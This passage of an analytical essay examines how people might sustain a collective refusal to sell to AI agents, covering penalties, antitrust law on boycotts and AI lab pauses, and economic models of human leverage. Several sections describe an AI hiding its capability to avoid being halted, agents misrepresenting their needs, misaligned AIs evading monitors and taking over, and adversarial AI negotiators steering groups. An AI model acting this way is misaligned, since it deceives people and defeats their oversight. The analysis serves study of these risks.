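Optimum's lenders apparently intend to have Optimum pay their financial adviser, PJT Partners. According to Optimum, PJT wants any deal to require Optimum to pay monthly fees of $200,000, a transaction fee of $15 million and a discretionary fee of $5 million. A refusal coalition could make the same demand, but its advisers would have to trust that the coalition would win.

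### Selling through one body

A collective mandate goes further than a promise not to sell alone. Members authorise one organisation to negotiate and license on their behalf. If the mandate is exclusive, a member has no right left to sell, so an AI company that paid her for a licence could not rely on it. Like the rule that voids a lender's forbidden sale, an exclusive mandate protects the group without requiring a penalty as large as the buyer's wealth.

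Danish news publishers have had a body of this kind, DPCMO, since 2021. It represents nearly all the country's news media. It first focused on search engines and social networks, and reached agreements with Google and Microsoft in 2023. In 2024 it turned to AI and threatened to sue OpenAI if the company did not pay for members' work.

A threat to sue is a sign that a mandate has limits. Publishers can withhold a licence, but an AI company may already have copied their articles and can keep using them unless a court stops it. Denmark's publishers also control only a small part of what AI companies train on. They have the most bargaining power where a company needs current news in Danish, which would be hard to get from anyone else.

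A mandate also changes whom a buyer would try to influence. AI agents dealing with ten separate suppliers have to persuade three of them, but if the ten sell through one body, the agents might need to persuade only its negotiators. The suppliers could guard against this by voting on any deal themselves, as the lenders do.

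## Competition law and the enforceability of refusal pacts

Penalties for leaving, rules that void a forbidden sale and exclusive mandates all depend on courts to enforce them. Courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract, and an agreement among competitors not to sell often violates competition law.

A penalty of 17 in the ten suppliers' contract should hold the group together if members are sure a court will enforce it. If they expect a court to throw the contract out, the penalty deters nobody, and the agents can again split the group for 0.40. If they see an even chance of enforcement, the penalty has to be 34. A deposit depends less on the courts, but whoever holds the money is helping to run an arrangement that may be illegal, and a member who leaves might sue to recover the deposit.

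An unlawful pact is also dangerous for the members who stay. Under US law, the victims of a cartel can sue for three times what it cost them, as Optimum did. If the agents concede terms worth 60 and their owners later win such a case, the suppliers owe 180, or 18 each. Each supplier gained only 4 from the refusal, so even a one-in-four chance of losing the case would make it not worth joining. The Justice Department also rewards leaving, because it normally doesn't prosecute the first cartel member to confess.

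### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts don't apply this literally. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the two approaches they take instead. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, condemning them without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices or limit output are the standard examples.

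Courts condemn some group boycotts outright and judge others by their effects on competition. When competitors jointly refuse to sell until the buyer pays more, courts treat the refusal as price-fixing, which is illegal without any weighing of its effects. But in 1985 the Supreme Court held that a cooperative's expulsion of a member office-supply shop should be judged by its effects, unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed.

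Either way, there has to be an agreement for a refusal to be illegal. A supplier who decides alone to stop selling breaks no law, even if the other nine happen to decide the same thing. But the ten suppliers need a pact to start a refusal, and the law may forbid that pact.

### The lawyers who stopped taking cases

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court found a collective refusal illegal even though it had worked almost perfectly.

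In 1983, Washington, D.C. paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 out of court to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, but about 100 of them got most of it. After the mayor told lawyers he sympathised but had no money to raise their fees, about 100 lawyers resolved to take no new cases after 6 September without an increase.

About 90 per cent of the regulars kept to the boycott. At most 13 went on taking cases, and they were soon overloaded. The public defenders were swamped within days, and the city's other lawyers mostly disliked criminal work and supported the boycott. Within ten days, officials thought the system was about to collapse. The city council raised the fee to $35 on 20 September, and the lawyers went back to work the next day. The boycott seems to have held without a penalty for leaving it, probably because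 the city had no substitute for the lawyers and gave in after two weeks.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, then brought a case against the lawyers' association. A judge within the agency wanted to dismiss it, reasoning that better pay would attract more lawyers and that city officials thought the result beneficial. The commission disagreed, pointing out that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year, and ordered the association not to start another boycott.

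The Supreme Court agreed that the boycott was illegal per se. It made no difference that higher fees might get poor defendants better lawyers, or that the boycotters were asking for legislation. The FTC did not have to prove that the boycotters had market power.

The ten suppliers are in much the same position as these lawyers. They are independent businesses withholding what they sell in order to raise its price, and a good cause would probably not excuse them under competition law.

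### Strikes and political boycotts

Unlike the lawyers, employees can legally refuse together to work. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and later laws and rulings allow unions to strike over pay as long as they act in their own interest and do not conspire with businesses. This exemption has usually excluded independent contractors, including many of the photographers and writers whose work is used to train AI. In 2022, however, a federal appeals court applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who were independent contractors, because their dispute was about pay for their labour. A photographer licensing an old archive would find it harder to argue that she was selling labour.

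Researchers at AI companies are employees, so a strike over their pay would normally be exempt from competition law. A walkout meant to slow AI development is less certain to be exempt, since it is not about their own terms of work. One helpful precedent is a 1982 Supreme Court case about dockworkers who had refused to load goods for the Soviet Union in protest at its invasion of Afghanistan. The Court held that their political motive did not remove the protection federal law gives strikers against court injunctions.

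The First Amendment's guarantees of free speech and assembly give political boycotts separate protection. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co*, also from 1982. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had organised a boycott of white-owned businesses in a Mississippi county to press for social change. It used social pressure to recruit participants, including publishing the names of people who still shopped at those businesses (Carroll, *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co*). The businesses sued. The Court held that states have broad power to regulate economic activity but no comparable right to prohibit peaceful political activity, so the boycotters were not liable for losses caused by the nonviolent parts of their campaign.

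The lawyers in Washington relied on this ruling and lost, because they had refused in order to gain an economic advantage for themselves. People who boycotted AI agents until lawmakers restricted them would have a much better claim to protection. They could also publish the names of anyone who broke the boycott, which would discourage people from leaving even if no contract bound them. But if they demanded licensing fees as well as restrictions, a court might treat them as it treated the lawyers.

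### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition and makes them automatically void, so a court could not enforce a penalty against a party that left one. Agreements that improve products or promote technical progress are exempt if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A joint pause would qualify only if greater safety counted as an improvement.

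Europe is more lenient toward freelancers. In 2022 the European Commission said it would not act against solo self-employed people who bargain together with a much stronger business over their working conditions. AI companies should probably expect less leniency. The EU's antitrust chief thinks competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

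### When AI developers agree to pause

Felstead wrote his article after Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if its peers verifiably did the same. In form, a joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, which is a limit on output. For it to work, the companies have to commit to it, notify one another when a pause begins, allow someone to check that they have stopped, and face consequences if they carry on. Felstead's central point is that these features also prove that an agreement exists and show its terms. A minimum participation clause would add to the evidence, because it would state in writing that each company was stopping on condition that the others did.

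He thinks the most developed plan is one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. They investigate the danger, reduce it, and resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The plan has four versions, and Felstead's assessment of the legal risk varies a great deal between them:

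| Version | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor that the others also use | Easier to defend, but still uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A law | Little or none |

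Developers that use a mutual auditor sign nothing with one another, but one company's failed test still stops another's work. US courts have also found conspiracies where several companies each signed matching contracts with one middleman because the others were doing so.

Developers could argue that a pause is necessary for safety, but a similar defence failed in 1978. An association of engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and fall mostly on people who had no part in any transaction.

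Many antitrust specialists are less worried than he is. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them about agreements to slow AI for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, and several thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under existing law. One suggested using a standard-setting organisation. This may be the most promising design, because courts usually weigh the merits of a safety standard instead of condemning it outright. A rule that no model may be released until it passes a test could also achieve much of what a pause would. But another panellist warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards, and someone else doubted that the 1978 ruling lets courts weigh safety against competition at all.

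The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Much safety work does not require anyone to pause development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists testing one another's models, reporting incidents and sharing computing power, all of which should be easier to defend under competition law than a pause.

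Companies may face a lawsuit before they sign anything. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown across the industry, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers claim the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and cite the "Pacing the Frontier" statement as an early sign of it. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules.

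The suit may fail if its only evidence is public statements, since calling for an agreement is not the same as making one. It still supports Felstead's warning that the prospect of years in court and triple damages could deter companies from making agreements that judges might eventually uphold.

### Ways to make a refusal lawful

The safest solution is for a government to order the refusal, because companies that stop to obey the law are not conspiring. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a California programme that made raisin growers hold back part of their crop to keep prices up. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution for AI, though the least likely in the near term. A law could also deter leavers better than a contract does, because it can impose prison sentences as well as fines, and an outside buyer could reimburse only the fines.

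An antitrust exemption would let competitors agree among themselves. American farmers have had one since 1922 that lets them market their crops together. For AI, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July 2026 bill that would exempt companies sharing information about threats. Senators also sought to add an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. Permission to talk or share information would not let companies agree to stop together.

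The request met strong opposition. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption while lobbying for new regulations, which he thinks would protect them from new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The companies later sought a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is understandable, because a joint slowdown could protect the companies already in the lead even if they wanted it for safety.

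An exemption would also not guarantee that a court would enforce a penalty. American courts usually enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable compared with the harm from breaking the contract, but the penalty has to rise with the buyer's gain. When three of the ten suppliers leave, the other seven lose 6 each, or 42 in total. Three penalties of 17 come to 51, which could pass as a rough estimate of that harm. But if the agents had 600 to save, the three would have to forfeit 588 between them, although the others would still lose only 42.

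Agency guidance is a more modest option. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 (Epstein Becker & Green, *FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comments on Business Collaboration Guidance*). Several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November members of the Chamber's panel were still asking for guidance on AI. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a particular plan.

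A refusal coalition could ask for such a letter before anyone signed. But guidance and letters do not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so they would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. A member that left the coalition could still argue in court that the contract was illegal.

A treaty would avoid the competition law problem by making governments the members of the pact. In 1981 a US appeals court dismissed a price-fixing suit against the governments in OPEC, the oil exporters' group, because it did not want to judge the acts of foreign states. Under an AI treaty, each government could order its own companies to pause and punish those that did not. A treaty would also cover several countries, whereas an American exemption would give no protection against European competition law. Governments would still need a reason to stay in the treaty, and trade law limits the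 sanctions they can use against one another.

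## How AI agents differ from earlier buyers of defection

Even a contract enforceable in court has to be strong enough to withstand the buyer it faces. So far that buyer has needed three suppliers and stood to save 60, which could describe a cable company as easily as a group of AI agents. AI agents may differ from earlier buyers by needing fewer people every year and being able to make more private offers. Markets and experiments provide some evidence about the offers, but claims about how long AI will need people rest on models and forecasts.

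### How many people AI agents need

People already sell work to AI agents on a small scale. The website RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets agents hire people for tasks such as those that need a body. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a study of 779 listings, of which 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an AI agent. Nobody can check these labels from the public data. One listing paid €9 for walking in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing gave no reason, but someone did it. A person could break a collective refusal in the same way, without knowing who was buying or why.

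In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI research organisation METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 per cent within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many workers AI would need at an earlier stage, when it runs everything but still relies on people for physical tasks, perhaps with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the work is so scattered. Getting something from a mine in Chile, for example, requires somebody at that mine.

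RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles. If AI agents needed 10,000 people and could direct anyone, stopping them would require almost 99 per cent of the people on that one website to refuse. Even tens of millions of people would be only around 1 per cent of the world's workers, so a general refusal looks hopeless while agents need so few.

People with rare skills could have more leverage. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because textbooks leave out much of what the technicians know. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable. If Cotra is right, a technician who sells recordings of her work also reduces her colleagues' leverage, and they cannot recover it by striking later.

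### When humans keep leverage

In Mohseni's model, described at the start, the human share of resources is at most 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is how productive the AI would be without people. The full version also includes how much humans need and how much damage they can do.

Let *x*ₕ be the share of resources that would leave humans as well off as they were before AI. It is less than the whole because AI makes resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, if AI has made resources in human hands four times as productive, humans need a quarter of them.

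As before, an AI with capability *κ* gets *κ*(1 − *x*) by leaving humans a share *x*, and *κθ* if talks fail, but humans can now cut the second amount by *κγ*. An AI that does not care about humans therefore agrees only if

*κ*(1 − *x*) > *κ*(*θ* − *γ*), which means *x* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Humans end up better off than before AI only if *x* is greater than *x*ₕ. A deal that satisfies both sides can exist only if

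*x*ₕ < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

Suppose humans need 25 per cent, and that this is also enough to keep them working:

| AI's productivity without humans (*θ*) | Loss humans can inflict (*γ*) | Upper limit on the human share | Enough for humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 30% | Yes |
| 80% | 0 | 20% | No |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | No |

In the last row, humans have nothing left to withhold and can rely only on the damage they can do. This leverage also tends to shrink as the AI's potential output grows, because *γ* is a fraction of that output. Losing 10 units matters much less to an AI that can produce 1,000 than to one that can produce 100.

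Meeting the condition does not guarantee humans a good deal. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay people only enough to keep them working or what they would have had without a deal, whichever is more. Either amount may be less than they had before AI.

Mohseni proves the condition but assumes that *θ* rises and *γ* falls as AI becomes more capable. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, *θ* may never reach 100 per cent. If it does, humans without other leverage depend on the AI caring about them, which is what Mohseni means by alignment.

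### Which humans keep it

In this model, whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere has the leverage. Mohseni points out that people could then be better off on average than before AI, even if most were worse off.

This matters for plans to govern AI through control of chips and data centres, because everyone else would depend on how the controlling group treated them. Mohseni compares that group to governments that need little tax from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

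A pact among the ten suppliers can stop them from undercutting one another, but it can't stop a supplier outside the pact from undercutting them. Before the ten work out a penalty, they need to know who else could sell the same thing.

### From three suppliers to one

Suppose the agents learn to manage with fewer suppliers. As before, only suppliers who refuse get the concession, and the agents can either pay leavers a flat price or make contingent offers to one more supplier than they need. The penalty has to be large enough to make both unprofitable:

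| Suppliers the agents need | Suppliers who must refuse | Penalty that stops flat offers | Penalty that stops contingent offers | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 9 | 26 | 22 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 56 | 32 | 56 |
| 0 | Refusal has no effect | – | – | None is enough |

When the agents need only one supplier, they can offer it everything they hoped to save. The penalty therefore jumps to 56, although each supplier still gains only 4 from the refusal. When the agents need no suppliers, they have no reason to make a concession or pay a bribe, and a penalty would only hurt members who had to stop refusing.

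Greater independence may also reduce what the agents lose by going without suppliers. If that loss fell to 40, the agents would not concede 60, and the suppliers could win at most 4 each. With three suppliers needed, a penalty of 12 would then be enough. But each member would net only 2 from the refusal, and if the agents' loss fell below 20, ten suppliers could not recover their lost income.

The suppliers may not know which row of the table applies to them. If they set a penalty of 17 because they think the agents need three suppliers, but the agents need only one, the agents can end the refusal for a little over 21. Mohseni's model gives one reason to expect such mistakes. In it, if humans would halt a highly capable AI, and the AI gives up little enough by hiding, the AI does better to hide its capability, whether or not it is aligned. Before a refusal starts, the agents might similarly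 want to appear to still need many suppliers, but once it has started they would rather appear to need none. A coalition should therefore not rely on what the agents say about how many suppliers they need.

### Rival AIs and unmade goods

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He models an AI far stronger than humans that does not care about them but wants what they produce. He thinks the worst catastrophe happens only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape to a rival, and the AI is too impatient to protect its future income.

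Suppose the AI can seize 10 from people this year, but they will then flee to a rival and leave it with only 2 a year. If it takes 6 every year instead, they will stay. Taking 6 is better if the AI values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. The same calculation applies when people have nowhere to flee, because those who lose everything have less reason to produce. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

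In his bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, since it would seize any surplus. To get more, the AI has to pay them in advance, because it cannot seize goods that have not been produced.

This is a kind of collective refusal, and part of it needs no contract because nobody wants to produce a surplus that the AI will seize. But Thompson treats humanity as a single producer. If many people could make the same goods, each might accept an advance worth only slightly more than living at subsistence, so they would still need a pact to get a good price.

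The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they apply different tests. Thompson asks whether humans avoid the worst outcome, and his better outcomes include one in which an AI taxes them heavily and gives nothing in return. Mohseni asks whether humans are at least as well off as before AI. Thompson also assumes that human output remains worth having in his better outcomes. In Mohseni's model, competition between AIs can get people the full value of what they supply, but it does not increase the AIs' need for it. Rival AIs bid the human share up to 1 − *θ*, which is 30 per cent when *θ* is 70 per cent but only 5 per cent when *θ* is 95 per cent.

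Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, they might pay it to stop. People would then be the buyers, using whatever wealth they still had.

Rivalry could help the ten suppliers in another way. Suppose the buyer is six agents, each of which would bear 10 of the concession, and all six benefit if any of them breaks the refusal. Each would prefer that another pay for the bribes. A penalty of 4.5 would be enough to stop any one of them from paying alone, but 17 would be needed if they pooled their money. However, if the suppliers an agent bribed would deal only with that agent, it might pay more to get ahead of its rivals. As Mohseni notes, copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may also bargain as a single party.

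### The money and the number of offers

AI agents worth billions could easily afford the concession the suppliers want, but they would still rather pay 0.40 in bribes than concede 60. Mohseni considers a similar argument, that growth will let an AI keep humans with only a small share of its resources, and replies that an AI that doesn't care about people still loses something with every unit it leaves them.

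Wealth matters more when a penalty has made bribery expensive. If the agents needed one supplier and had 600 at stake, the penalty would have to be 596. People may find it harder to put up such sums, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that if AI replaces workers' labour, money will no longer flow mainly to them.

There is better evidence that software can negotiate with many people at once. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports a claim by Pactum, which sells the negotiating software, that the software helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved it 3 per cent on average. About three quarters of the suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. The software was much less capable than today's agents.

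In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them without asking anyone to approve a deal. The models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees actually exchanged the goods.

A buyer trying to split a refusal would need similar abilities to find out what each member wanted, make her a suitable offer and adjust it after she replied. Human negotiators could do this with ten suppliers but hardly with ten million, whereas AI agents might be able to work through a very long list in an afternoon. In the Copenhagen experiment, approaching customers one at a time worked better than approaching them together.

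AI agents could probably also keep more of their offers secret than earlier buyers could. A member might receive an offer in a private chat, agree to a payment that looked like pay for ordinary work, and never deal with another person. But no one in Project Deal was trying to break a pact, so how well agents would do this is still conjecture.

### Whether people would believe an AI agent

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot sign a contract in its own name or own the money it offers. The company or person running it can do both, but a supplier may not know who that is. Anthropic says that policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals on people's behalf do not yet exist.

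This uncertainty gives the suppliers limited help because it mainly weakens contingent offers. Without a penalty, the agents could still pay three suppliers 12.30 in cash. If they needed only one supplier, they could pay her in advance, so distrust would not reduce the penalty of 56.

The agents could also use an intermediary. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, where a third party keeps the money until the person has done the job. If the agents deposited 12.30 with someone the suppliers trusted, their contingent offers would be credible again. All four suppliers would leave, and the agents would get back all but 0.40.

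A reputation for paying is another substitute for a court. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a network on which agents can settle small payments and build lasting reputations without humans. If agents acquired similar reputations among people, they could make the kind of promise Dal Bó's outsider relies on.

People may also trust an AI because they do not realise it is one. Customers in *Naked Exclusion* were warier of terms set by a computer, but participants in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) trusted an AI significantly more than a human who followed the same instructions. They communicated with both for seven days, and 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified the AI only after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI. The study concerned scams that build an emotional bond, so it is weak evidence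 about whether people would believe a business offer, but it is a reason not to count on their suspicion.

AI agents' promises about the distant future should be harder to believe than those of earlier buyers. In Mohseni's model, an AI that is becoming more powerful has reason to demand better terms later, so humans may halt its development even when a binding promise would have left both sides better off. The best time to make such a promise binding is while humans still have leverage. The suppliers should likewise ask for the concession in money or property they can keep, because agents that expect to need no one in five years may stop paying licence fees that are due for ten.

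Legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that humans and AIs can trade repeatedly. These rights could make a concession more reliable, but they would probably also make private offers more credible.

### AI tools for the suppliers

The suppliers could use AI themselves to monitor members, for example by searching for signs that a member's archive had reached the agents or by comparing members' sales records. If the agents need only one supplier and the group would catch half of those who sold in secret, the penalty has to be 112. If AI raised the detection rate to 90 per cent, the penalty could fall to about 62.

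An AI assistant could also turn away private offers before a member saw them, much as some contracts forbid lenders to talk to the borrower. It could instead pass every offer on to the whole group. These uses are conjecture, but they seem safer than letting an AI decide whether to accept a deal.

If a buyer had a stronger AI model than its suppliers, they could accept poor terms without noticing. In Project Deal's simulated markets, some participants had Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating for them and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for about $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for about $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

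*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that groups of AI negotiators accept unfavourable offers, and that a single adversarial participant can influence the others, steer the final agreement or form a coalition against another party. Suppliers who each let an AI agent vote for them on a collective refusal might therefore be easier to split than suppliers who voted themselves.

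The suppliers also need to know whether their monitors are aligned. Mohseni models a population of AIs in which aligned ones leave humans a share of resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. Suppose aligned AIs leave 30 per cent, and monitors remove 80 per cent of the resources of any misaligned AI they catch. If monitors catch three quarters of the misaligned AIs, those AIs lose 60 per cent on average, which is more than the aligned ones give up. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs spread. Once more than half the population is misaligned, their average loss falls below 30 per cent and they take over.

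A refusal coalition could have this problem from the start, because the best monitoring tools might come from the companies whose agents it is refusing. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. For the suppliers, that could mean using simpler software they control and having people check the cases it flags.
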